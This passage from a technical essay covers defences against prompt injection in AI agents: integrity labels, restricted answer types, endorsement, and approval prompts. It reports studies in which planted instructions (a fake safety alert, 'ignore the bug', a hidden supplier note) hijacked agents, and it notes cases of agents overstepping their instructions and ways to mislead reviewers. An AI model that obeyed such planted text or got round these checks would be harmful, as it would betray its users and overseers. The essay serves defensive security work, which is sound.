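| Dual LLM | Yes, if no quarantined text reaches the planner | No | No |
| CaMeL | Yes, though data may select a branch | Yes, within its policies | No |
| FIDES | For calls that require a trusted context | Yes, within its policies | No |
| Prompt Flow Integrity | For privileged calls, unless the user accepts outside text as instructions | The user decides at each alert | No |
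| Language-Based Agent Control | For calls that require the user's level | Yes, within its policies | No |

None of the designs provides tool integrity, because they all assume that the tools work as described. A malicious email tool could copy every message to an attacker, even if the planner chose the correct recipient.

CaMeL's full rating for instruction integrity is slightly too high. Qu and colleagues reason that untrusted data cannot affect the flow of its program, but the fake cookie banner did so by selecting a branch. The attacker could not add a step, which is still a strong guarantee, but it is weaker than having no influence on which steps run.

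Language-Based Agent Control deliberately gives up some instruction integrity. If a web page contains an instruction to run another search, the subagent may follow it, although the user never asked for the search. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for letting the subagent follow links, provided that its remaining tools are harmless. A web search is not harmless if the subagent can put private data in the query, so the system also has to check confidentiality labels.

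The definition also allows for delegation. If a user explicitly tells an agent to follow a recipe from a website, Qu and colleagues count the resulting actions as authorized, within the scope the user delegated. But a user who says "Do what Jane's email says" has not stated the scope, and the software cannot reliably infer it.

Data flow integrity depends on policies that somebody has to write for each tool. Qu and colleagues expect this to become impractical for agents that use large collections of tools from outside developers. Willison is also uneasy about leaving such rules to users, and admits to having trouble with them even after two decades of work on application security.

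## Passing low-integrity results upward in restricted forms

A planner that receives no information from outside email cannot decide whether to book a meeting that an outsider has requested, so the quarantined model has to report something. If that model is allowed to write free text, an outsider can use it to send instructions to the planner. A system can limit the report to a form that cannot carry instructions, such as a yes or no, a number, or a choice from a fixed list.

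### One yes or no about a meeting

Suppose the user asks the mailbox assistant to check her last three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. Costa and colleagues describe how the FIDES planner can do this:

```
#emails = read_emails(number=3)
#answer = query_llm("Is there a meeting request?", #emails, output=bool)
inspect(#answer)                       # the planner sees: true
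#event  = query_llm("Extract the event details", #emails, output=event)
set_event(#event)
```

The `query_llm` tool sends a question to the quarantined model, and `output` sets the form of the answer. The emails and the event details stay hidden in variables. The planner reads only `#answer` and stops if it is false.

A malicious email can change the answer to true and put an unwanted event in the calendar, but it cannot make the planner call `send_message`, because the planner never reads the email's text.

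The yes-or-no answer protects only the planner's choice of tool. The event's title, time and guests still come from the emails, so a stranger could put a phishing link in the title. The developer has to either allow this in the policy for `set_event` or restrict those fields too, for example by allowing only guests from the user's contacts.

The strictest rule allows a tool call only if everything that influenced it is trusted. Even this plan breaks that rule, because the planner has read one untrusted answer. Costa and colleagues suggest relaxing the rule here, since a single true or false is unlikely to carry a prompt injection. A planner with more than two options could ask for a choice from a list, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email.

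### How constrained decoding enforces the form

Constrained decoding can limit the quarantined model's answer to `true` or `false` from outside the model. Instructing the model to give only those answers is not enough, because a stranger's email may contain instructions to write something else. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program running the model rules out each token that would break the required form and picks from the rest, so even a model that an attacker completely controls can write only `true` or `false`.

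Ordinary code can also check the answer after the model has written it. This guarantees the same form, but the developer has to decide what happens when an answer fails. If the program shows the planner the rejected text so that the planner can try again, any attack in that text reaches the planner.

Constrained decoding never produces a malformed answer, but it forces the model to choose an option even when none fits. If an email only hints at a meeting, the model must still pick true or false, so a third option such as "unclear" is often worth adding.

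FIDES records the form in the label. It orders types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

Here `enum` means a choice from the listed options and `string` means free text. Each label pairs a security label ℓ with a type μ, and the join works on both parts:

(ℓ₁, μ₁) ⊔ (ℓ₂, μ₂) = (ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, μ₁ ⊔ μ₂)

If we leave out confidentiality, the answer about the meeting has the label (U, bool). The answer is still untrusted, but a policy can allow (U, bool) for `set_event` and block (U, string). This exception has the same effect as an endorsement.

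Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their tests because most tasks in their benchmark did not need it. Their results therefore do not measure how typed answers perform in practice.

### Counting bits

A choice among k options carries log₂(k) bits of information:

| Answer | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight tools | 8 | 3 |
| A day of the year | 365 | about 8.5 |
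| An eight-digit account number | 100,000,000 | about 26.6 |
| Free text of any length | no limit | no limit |

Each additional answer multiplies the number of possible combinations, so the bits add. Twenty yes-or-no answers carry 20 bits and allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, enough to single out one person in a city of a million. If the planner uses an email's content to choose the next tool from a list of ten, and does so twenty times, the sender can choose among 10²⁰ sequences of calls and so write the plan, even though each answer looks harmless by itself.

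The FIDES label does not record how many answers a context contains. The join of bool and bool is bool, so a context with twenty answers has the same type as a context with one. A developer who wants to limit the number of answers needs a separate counter.

Numbers also need a limit, because an attacker can encode text of any length as the digits of an unbounded integer. A planner is unlikely to decode such a number and obey it, but restricting the result to a rating from 0 to 10 removes the possibility.

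A result of only a few bits can still do a lot of harm. Suppose the assistant pays an invoice if the quarantined model reports that the manager has approved it. That answer is one bit, and a false "approved" sends the money to a fraudster. If the quarantined model instead picked one of 1,024 background colours for a newsletter, the answer would carry ten bits, but the worst outcome would be an ugly newsletter. The bit count limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose from, but not how bad they are. A developer therefore has to assume that the attacker picks every answer and decide whether the worst outcome is acceptable.

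### Three agents that pass only restricted types

*Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on three agents. The quarantined side could pass the planner only integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote. It could combine several of these in one answer and store free text in variables that the planner never read. The planner could pass information to the quarantined side without restriction.

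| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, restricted | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

The shopping agent used GPT-4o to search a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products for items that matched each of 500 requests. The shop had no customer reviews, so the researchers generated some. They then attacked the agent by adding a fake safety alert to one review of the product it was supposed to buy. The alert described the product as a banned substance and included an instruction to leave the page.

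In the restricted version, the quarantined model read each review and returned two integers, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for how relevant it was. The planner received the median of each score and the number of reviews. A few false values have little effect on a median. If four honest reviews score 7, 8, 8 and 9 and a hijacked one scores 0, the mean falls from 8 to 6.4 but the median stays at 8.

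This protection fails if most of the reviews are false. Jacob and colleagues consider that unlikely because an attacker would rarely control all of a product's reviews. But controlling two out of three is enough, and fake reviews are cheap. Their attack told the agent to leave the page, so the test does not cover a reviewer who tries to lower the scores.

The calendar agent negotiated meeting times by email. The researchers created calendars for 200 fictional people, put a secret code in every event description, and paired the people up. In the attack, the other party asked for the user's whole calendar. The ordinary agent leaked the code in 63 of 100 attempts.

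In the restricted version, the quarantined model read the emails and returned a list of hourly time slots. The planner, which could see the calendar but not the emails, compared the slots with the calendar and passed any new proposals to another model, which wrote the reply. The meeting's description, which might contain a video link, went into a variable and then into the calendar event. This leaves a stranger's text in the calendar, so a later run that reads the event needs to treat that text as untrusted.

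The bug-fixing agent used Claude Sonnet 4 on 247 real bug reports from a standard benchmark. The attack was an instruction, added to the end of each report, to ignore the bug and create an unrelated file. In the restricted version, the quarantined agent read the report and a read-only copy of the code, then passed on only a number identifying the faulty file and a list of line numbers. Ordinary code checked the format of this answer, and the planner then tried to repair those lines and run the project's tests.

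This planner had the bug's location but no description of what was wrong, and it fixed less than a third as many bugs as the ordinary agent. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the missing description. Part of it may come from the comparison, since they appear to have scored the restricted agent with the attack text present and the ordinary agent without it. They mention that a quarantined model could pass on the type of bug, but the version they tested did not. A list of common bug types might recover some of the loss, although many real bugs would not fit any of them.

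The zeros in the last column follow from the design, because the planner never sees the attacker's words. The attacker can still influence the planner, since a false bug report can direct it to any file in the project. Only an instruction in the planner's prompt limited which lines it could change. Jacob and colleagues also warn about plain deception. If a trading agent follows social media, an attacker can post false bad news about a company, and the typed answer will accurately reflect the bad mood.

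The method also needs a developer who knows the task well enough to design the form of the answer. CaMeL's planner writes a new program for each request, whereas Jacob and colleagues expect a programmer to build each application separately. They acknowledge that it can be hard to find a form that keeps the agent useful.

### Certified procedures

Long before language models, banks and other businesses had to accept data from outsiders, such as deposit slips, without letting it corrupt their accounts. In 1987, the computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson proposed a model in which only certified programs, called transformation procedures, can change protected data. A procedure that takes outside input must either convert it into protected data in a valid way or reject it, whatever the input's value.

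For the mailbox assistant, such a procedure could take the event details from the quarantined model and create the event only if all of these hold:

- The date is a real date within the next year.
- The time does not overlap another event.
- Every guest is in the user's contacts.
- The title is one of a few fixed phrases, such as "Meeting with" followed by a contact's name.

A programmer can check that this function behaves properly for any input, but nobody can do that for a language model. The model may therefore propose the event, but ordinary code has to make the final decision. The procedure guarantees that the event is well formed, though the meeting may still be unwanted.

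Clark and Wilson also required that the person who certifies a procedure not use it, and that every procedure log enough for someone to reconstruct what it did. An agent whose planner writes its own checks breaks the first rule.

### Robust declassification

A typed answer can also affect which secrets an agent releases. Robust declassification, which Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers defined in 2001, requires that an attacker who interferes with a program learn no more than one who only watches. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a one-line program that fails this test:

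p := u × s

The attacker can see p and set u, while s is secret. If u starts at zero, an attacker who only watches sees zero and learns nothing, but one who sets u to 1 can read s.

An assistant that tells outsiders when its user is free can have the same flaw. If it takes the day from an email, a stranger can write once for each day and learn the user's schedule for the whole week. Accepting only one of the seven days of the week from the email does not help, because the stranger still chooses which part of the calendar to read. If the user has instead told the assistant to offer her free times on Tuesday, no email can change what it releases.

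In *Enforcing Robust Declassification*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic describe a check that a compiler can make before a program runs, and extend robust declassification to programs that endorse data. Under such a check, untrusted data must not influence what the program releases unless the program first endorses that data. The developer can still let outsiders ask about any day, but has to endorse `day` explicitly in the code, where a reviewer can find and question the endorsement.

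### Endorsing only what the supplier could have known

Endorsement is risky when the data depends on a secret that its supplier should not know. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) gives the example of a sealed-bid auction. Alice sends her bid to an auctioneer. Bob cannot read it, but a flaw in the labels lets him submit a bid defined as Alice's bid plus one. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid as if Bob had chosen the number himself, and Bob wins at the lowest possible price.

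Suppose a user asks her assistant to collect quotes from two caterers by email and book the cheaper one. The quarantined model reads both emails in one prompt. Caterer A asks for $900, and caterer B writes, "Our price is one dollar less than the lowest other quote." The model returns 900 and 899, which a type check accepts because both are ordinary numbers.

Cecchetti and colleagues prevent this with a rule they call transparent endorsement. A program may endorse data only if its supplier was allowed to read everything that went into it. With labels that list the permitted readers, A's email has the label {user, A} and B's has {user, B}. Anything the model writes after reading both gets

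{user, A} ∩ {user, B} = {user}.

Caterer B is not on that list, so the program must not endorse B's price. If the assistant reads each email in a separate call, B's price keeps the label {user, B} and the program may endorse it. B then has to name a price without knowing A's.

Combining this rule with robust declassification gives nonmalleable information flow. Cecchetti and colleagues built a small programming language and proved that every program it accepts has this property.

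Kanniwadi and Myers found the original definition hard to interpret, partly because it depends on markers inside the program rather than on what an outsider can observe. They restate it as a comparison between two kinds of attacker. Write ⟦p | A⟧ for the behaviour of program p under attack A, including whatever the attacker learns. The program is secure if

for every real attacker A there is a weaker attacker A′ such that ⟦p | A⟧ ≈ ⟦p | A′⟧,

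where ≈ means that the two behave alike. For robust declassification, the weaker attacker can only watch. For nonmalleable information flow, the weaker attacker can change untrusted data but cannot base the change on secrets, as Bob did.

They also proved that, in programs their type checker accepts, a real attacker can do no more than one who can act only where the program endorses or declassifies something. A security reviewer can therefore concentrate on those places. The proof covers a small programming language, not a planner that improvises its next step, but a developer could write the code around the models in such a language.

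### Endorsement in the LLMbda calculus

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands designed LLMbda, a language of this kind for agents. Its programs can prompt a model, copy or clear a conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value and conversation has a label, and a program can raise a value's integrity only with an explicit `endorse` instruction. Garby and colleagues prefer this to the exception in FIDES, because with an exception nobody can tell from a given run whether a value passed as intended or leaked through.

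When a program endorses a value to T, the result gets this label:

- integrity = (integrity of the context) ⊔ T
- confidentiality = (confidentiality of the context) ⊔ (confidentiality of the value)

The context here means whatever led the program to reach the instruction. The resulting integrity is T ⊔ T = T in a trusted context and U ⊔ T = U in an untrusted one, where the endorsement therefore does nothing. If the assistant ran code that a stranger's email had shaped, an `endorse` in that code could not make anything trusted. The second line means that endorsing a secret never makes it public. A computer-checked proof shows that no combination of untrusted input and endorsement can move secrets into public results, apart from what an observer might learn from whether the program finishes.

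One mistaken endorsement can defeat the integrity protection. If a program endorses a stranger's text and then runs code built from it, that code runs in a trusted context and can make valid endorsements itself. Garby and colleagues suggest adding an extra mark to every endorsed value and refusing to endorse anything that already has one. They have not yet defined precisely what this guarantees.

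They also show how to limit endorsement to a short list of values:

```
bounded_endorse(v):
    w = endorse(v)
    if w is in the fixed list:
        return w        # trusted
    else:
        return v        # still untrusted
```

Endorsement has to come before the check against the list, even though the reverse order looks safer. Checking first would mean reading an untrusted value, which would make the context untrusted, so the later endorsement would have no effect. With n values on the list, each use should let through at most log₂(n) bits, though this limit has not yet been formally proved.

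Garby and colleagues built an agent in LLMbda and tested it on 16 banking tasks, three times each. Its planner writes a program, including any endorsements, and tries it on invented data before running it on the real account. With endorsement, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs using Qwen3.7-plus and 31 using MiMo-v2.5. Without it, the agent completed 30 and 26. The margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. However, three of the tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents, which it cannot do without endorsement.

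Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded against the version with endorsement. In about two thirds of the attack scenarios, the attacker needed a tool call that the plan would never contain, so keeping the planner away from the data was enough to stop the attack. Both successes came from a scenario in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, the agent would have refused to pay.

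A short list would not have helped with this task, because the agent has to endorse account numbers and amounts. These can take almost any value, so `bounded_endorse` would reject the ones the agent needs most. Garby and colleagues argue that the endorsement is legitimate because the user delegated the decision when she told the agent to follow the file. *APEX* (2026) also classifies attacks by what the user's task endorses, since an agent asked to summarize a web page cannot reject the page just because it is untrusted. But the user who delegated the payment to a file presumably meant the file as she last saw it.

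Clark and Wilson would also have objected to letting the planner decide what to endorse. The planner decides without having read the attacker's text, which is a real protection, but there is no independent check on whether it endorses too much.

### Checking the content as well as the form

For payments, an exact lookup protects better than a type restriction. As in the Trident example, ordinary code looks up the supplier in the company's own records and takes the account number from there. This guarantees that the money goes to an account in those records, but the amount still needs its own limit.

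The guarantee depends on an exact match and on a list that strangers cannot change. If the code accepts near matches, an attacker can register a company with a similar name. If the assistant adds new suppliers to the list from incoming email, an attacker can email to get on the list and then send an invoice.

Ordinary code can sometimes check the quarantined model's answer. For example, a program can add up an invoice's items to confirm a reported total of $900, or look at the calendar to confirm that the user is free at three o'clock. Once the check passes, it no longer matters whether an attacker influenced the answer, because the code has established the fact from trusted data. The guarantee covers only what the code checks, so adding up the items confirms the total but not that anyone delivered the goods. Tests on a bug fix give an even weaker guarantee, because a harmful change can pass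 all of them.

Asking several independent sources gives a guarantee only if enough of them are honest. If an attacker controls at most k of 2k + 1 ratings, the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest ratings. But code usually cannot check whether sources are independent. Three email addresses may belong to one person, and asking the quarantined model about the same email three times gives three answers that the same attack can corrupt. One source that the attacker cannot write to is more useful than many without that protection, and a phone number already on file is an example.

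A second model can also judge whether the first one's answer looks right. This may catch many attacks, but it only makes a successful one less likely. A judge that reads the original email is exposed to the same attack. If it sees only the typed answer, instructions in the email cannot reach it, but it has almost nothing to judge, since a false "approved" looks the same as a true one.

A high success rate is also less reassuring when the attacker can try again. If a judge has an independent 1 per cent chance of missing each attack, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Garby and colleagues reject this kind of inspection as a foundation because each new detector leads to a new way around it. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might mark a document as trusted after a prompt-injection detector has passed it, but warn against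 relying on such detectors so heavily that the other guarantees become weaker.

In the invoice example, code can confirm that the supplier is on the list, that the total is right and that the amount is within the limit. It can confirm the manager's approval only if the company records approvals somewhere that strangers cannot write to. In that case, the assistant should read the record and ignore any claim of approval in the email. If there is no such record, somebody has to ask the manager.

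## Asking a person to approve the upgrade

Most agents ask the user to decide questions that code cannot settle. When she approves a payment that a stranger's email influenced, she is endorsing it. Nothing in the labels or the code shows that the payment is legitimate, so the system relies on her judgement. How reliable that judgement is depends on what she sees on the screen and how many times the assistant has already asked her that day.

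The user can endorse either a single action or the data behind it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email listing ten jobs, each of which needs a consequential action. If the agent treats the email as untrusted, the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the agent does all ten jobs without asking again.

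One question is easier to answer carefully than ten, but a mistake can do more harm. If the user overlooks an instruction in the eighth job, the agent will treat it as trusted, and the integrity check will allow the actions that follow from it. The program also has to show the user exactly the text that the model will read, because an email can hide words in white type on a white background.

### Windows prompts in 2008

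User Account Control in Windows Vista gave Microsoft evidence on approval prompts long before AI agents existed. Administrators on home computers approved 89 per cent of these prompts in Vista and 91 per cent after Service Pack 1, its first major update. Fathi worried that people were answering out of habit because they saw so many prompts.

In one laboratory study, only 13 per cent of participants could say specifically why a prompt had appeared, and some did not remember seeing one. When Microsoft later tested new designs that showed where a file came from, highlighted verified publishers and worded the question more clearly, 83 per cent could explain the prompt. Fathi does not give the number of participants in either test. Users can understand that an installer is requesting administrator rights and still install a virus, and Fathi does not say whether those who understood the prompt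 made better decisions.

Vista also switched to a separate "secure desktop" before showing the prompt, so that malicious software could not trick people with an imitation. An agent needs similar protection, because if the model writes the description of the action the user is approving, a hijacked model can describe a harmful action in harmless words.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Most requests are legitimate, so even a careful person should approve nearly all of them. If 5 requests in every 1,000 are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5 per cent and someone who never reads the prompts approves 100 per cent. Their approval rates differ by only half a percentage point, even though only the perfect reviewer stops any attacks. The home users who refused about one Vista prompt in ten may well have refused mostly harmless programs.

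The more useful figure is the share of harmful requests that people refuse. To measure it, researchers have to plant some.

### Approval rates in coding agents

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, gives a figure of 97 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many people click without reading. By comparison, it notes, users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. That comparison is weak, since a user may reject a safe plan because she wants the work done differently.

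Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

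The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work and may have been less careful. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making automatic review the default. But these two facts seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

People refused more often in a test where bad requests were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which overreached. Participants who judged each action as it came up approved 40.3 per cent of the overreaching ones. Those who wrote rules in advance instead blocked about 25 percentage points less of the overreach. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but people who often see bad requests have more reason to keep reading them.

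According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of Claude Code users have at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a user might see a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` but not the contents of the script.

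Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. A "don't ask again" button can make a tired user's single approval permanent.

### Fewer prompts through sandboxes and automatic review

A sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that a program can reach, removes the need for many approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84 per cent. That sandbox lets the agent read files and change those in its workspace, but blocks network access by default. This works well for coding, where most steps stay on one machine. It would help the mailbox assistant much less, because the action that needs checking is sending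 an email to someone else.

OpenAI put an automatic reviewer at the edge of its sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by Codex, the company's coding agent:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 went outside it, and each would previously have interrupted the user.
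- The reviewer, a separate model, approved 713 of those and refused 7.
- After 4 of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. It stopped to ask the user about the other 3.

The reviewer approved about 99 per cent of real requests, more than the human users of Claude Code did. It also refused 90.3 per cent of test cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions, and 99.3 per cent of a set of prompt injection attacks. A high approval rate is therefore compatible with careful review. But Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead the reviewer, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

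Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results, which gives it some protection because a stranger's email cannot reach it directly. In an early test, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Without the results, the reviewer also cannot check where a tool call's arguments came from. If an agent tries to delete a job that the user never named, the reviewer cannot check whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. An integrity label could supply part of the number's history without exposing the reviewer to the text of the results.

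Most commercial products do not yet give users that kind of information. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examines five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They tended either to ask for approval often or to rely on AI reviewers that users could barely inspect or control.

### An agent that plans around the labels

Kolluri and colleagues tried to reduce prompts without relying on a model to judge whether an action is safe. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, runs on top of FIDES. The ordinary FIDES planner does not know the policies, so it may open a stranger's email unnecessarily and then need approval for every consequential action that follows. PRUDENTIA plans to avoid this:

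1. Each tool's description includes its policy, and the planner keeps track of its own context label.
2. Before opening a variable that hides untrusted data, the planner has to explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it intends to make next.
3. If those calls are consequential, it can ask the user to endorse the data, which keeps the context trusted. If they are not, it can open the data without asking and let the context become untrusted.

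In one test, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link from an email. The agent only had to show her this information, so it opened the hidden text without an endorsement and finished with no approval prompts.

The planner chooses when to seek an endorsement, but ordinary code decides whether an action needs approval, so a hijacked planner cannot skip the approval prompt. Kolluri and colleagues left out a similar option for declassifying data. They preferred to have the user approve each release, because whether someone may see a secret depends on who that person is and why they would see it.

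They measure autonomy in two ways. Let v(τ) be the number of tool calls in a run τ that break the policy and therefore need a person. The first measure, called HITL load (for "human in the loop"), adds these up over all the tasks that the agent completes:

HITL load = Σ v(τᵢ), over completed tasks i

The second is the share of n tasks that the agent completes with at most k interventions each:

TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

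TCR@0 is thus the share of tasks completed with no human help, and TCR@∞ is the share completed with as much help as needed.

Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. The basic agent needed approval for every consequential action. The next one tracked labels and asked only when an action broke the policy. FIDES also hid untrusted data in variables. These are the averages with GPT-5, the newest model they tested:

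| Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with no approvals | HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA needed less than a fifth of the approvals that FIDES did and completed about as many tasks. With the older GPT-4o, however, its approval load was 23.8, compared with 7.8 for FIDES, and it completed fewer tasks without help. Planning around labels therefore seems to need a model that is good at planning. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA also cost roughly twice as much per task as FIDES, before any attempt to reduce the cost.

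HITL load leaves out failed tasks, so an agent can lower its load by completing fewer tasks. It also counts endorsing a whole email as one intervention, the same as approving one message, although the endorsement gives an attacker more to gain.

The second benchmark, WASP, tests web-browsing agents on imitation GitLab and Reddit sites. PRUDENTIA hid everything users had written and left the buttons and text boxes visible. In 84 test cases with each of four models, no attack succeeded and the agent needed no approvals. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15 to 29 per cent of GitLab cases and 36 to 61 per cent of Reddit cases, depending on the model. PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent in every comparison, because the distracting text never reached the planner.

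The WASP tasks were easy for this design, though. The user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read what strangers had written. Kolluri and colleagues expect plain FIDES to do about as well.

No people took part in either test. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve the harmless actions and stop the ones an attacker had caused. The second assumption is optimistic, because Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Fewer prompts may help people concentrate, but the study didn't test this.

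### Prompts that name the new readers

Labels can also improve what a prompt tells the user. Microsoft published an example policy for a tool that posts messages to a Teams channel. In outline, it works like this:

```
if the context is trusted:
    allow
members = everyone in the channel
readers = everyone who may read the message's content
missing = members − readers
if missing is empty:
    allow
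otherwise:
    ask the user, naming the people in `missing`
```

Suppose Alex's agent has read a stranger's web page and now wants to post Priya's sales figures, from the earlier example, to a channel whose members are Alex, Priya and Marco:

missing = {Alex, Priya, Marco} − {Alex, Priya} = {Marco}

The prompt warns Alex that posting the message would reveal its content to Marco. An ordinary prompt would ask only whether the agent may post to the channel, and Alex might not remember that Marco is in it. The published version lists account IDs, long strings of letters and digits, so a usable prompt would need to show names instead.

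Under this policy, a person approves a declassification rather than an endorsement. If Marco were not in the channel, the agent could post without a prompt, even if the stranger's page had put a false figure in the message. If Alex asked for the post while the context was still trusted, the agent would send it to Marco without a warning, because the policy treats a trusted context as sufficient permission.

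For integrity, a prompt could name the source of the untrusted data. Before the mailbox assistant makes a payment, for example, it could tell the user that the account number came from an email sent by someone outside the company. She would then know to check the account number.

Integrity labels would make approval prompts less frequent, but most would still be false alarms. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 consequential calls, two of them because of an attack. If labels reduce the prompts from 1,000 to 50, including both of the calls caused by the attack, the user still sees 24 harmless requests for every harmful one.

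### Whether people decide better

No published experiment seems to have tested prompts that appear only when labels show a policy violation. Microsoft suggests these prompts can be more effective but reports no test with people, and Kolluri and colleagues leave prompt design to future work.

The closest evidence comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoices into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

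They divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
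| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version showed a statement above the buttons that the file came from the full invoices and would go to the auditor. It did not flag the request as a violation, so the user still had to compare the request with her own restriction. A monitor that tracked where each file came from would supply such statements, and labels could too.

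Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, approvals of harmful requests were 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with or without the stated consequence.

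These volunteers knew little about the agent's work beyond what the prompt showed, and on average half the requests they saw were harmful. If only one request in 25, or one in 500, is harmful, a user may stop reading even a very clear prompt. The statements in the study were also all correct. In a separate test, the monitor caught 107 of 120 violations, so a real user would sometimes get a reassuring prompt, or no prompt, when there was a violation. Hossain and colleagues want to test next whether people notice when the statement is wrong.

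## How often real systems raise trust unsafely

An upgrade is any step that gives data or a process more trust than it had before. A user who approves a harmful payment upgrades something an attacker controls, and code and operating systems can make the same mistake. Anyone planning an agent would like to know what share of upgrades are mistakes of this kind.

### What a rate would need

Suppose a system receives N requests for upgrades in a year. An attacker has influenced a fraction a of them, and the system wrongly grants a fraction m of those. Then

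unsafe upgrades = N × a × m.

A system that handles a million requests a year, with a check that misses 5 per cent of attacks, would make 5 unsafe upgrades a year if attackers influenced one request in 10,000, and 500 if they influenced one in 100.

No published study appears to measure both fractions for one system. Experiments measure m because researchers plant the attacks themselves, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Records of ordinary use count requests but rarely separate those caused by attackers from the rest. OpenAI's figures for its automatic reviewer, for example, don't show whether an attacker was behind any of the requests it approved.

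A list of known flaws isn't enough to calculate either fraction, because one flaw may affect a single laboratory machine or millions of upgrades, and the list gets longer when more people search for flaws. Such lists still help explain why upgrades go wrong, and Windows has an unusually long one.

### Automatic elevation in Windows

In Windows, elevation means starting a program at high integrity with administrator rights. Vista prompted users for most elevations. In Windows 7, Microsoft reduced the prompts by letting some of its own programs elevate automatically. Users could still choose to see every prompt, but few changed the default.

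James Forshaw of Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, explains that attackers could repurpose some of these programs to gain administrator rights silently. Microsoft had exempted the programs because it trusted their code, but their behaviour also depended on the settings they read, and less trusted programs could change some of those settings.

By January 2026, a public collection called UACMe listed 81 techniques for bypassing User Account Control to get administrator rights. Major Windows updates have closed some of them, though Microsoft never officially acknowledges such fixes. Others still work on the latest version of Windows 11, and malware regularly uses known techniques. The count doesn't measure how many elevations to administrator rights are malicious.

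The list is long partly because Microsoft has not treated these bypasses as urgent to fix, since it classifies User Account Control as a security feature and not as a security boundary.

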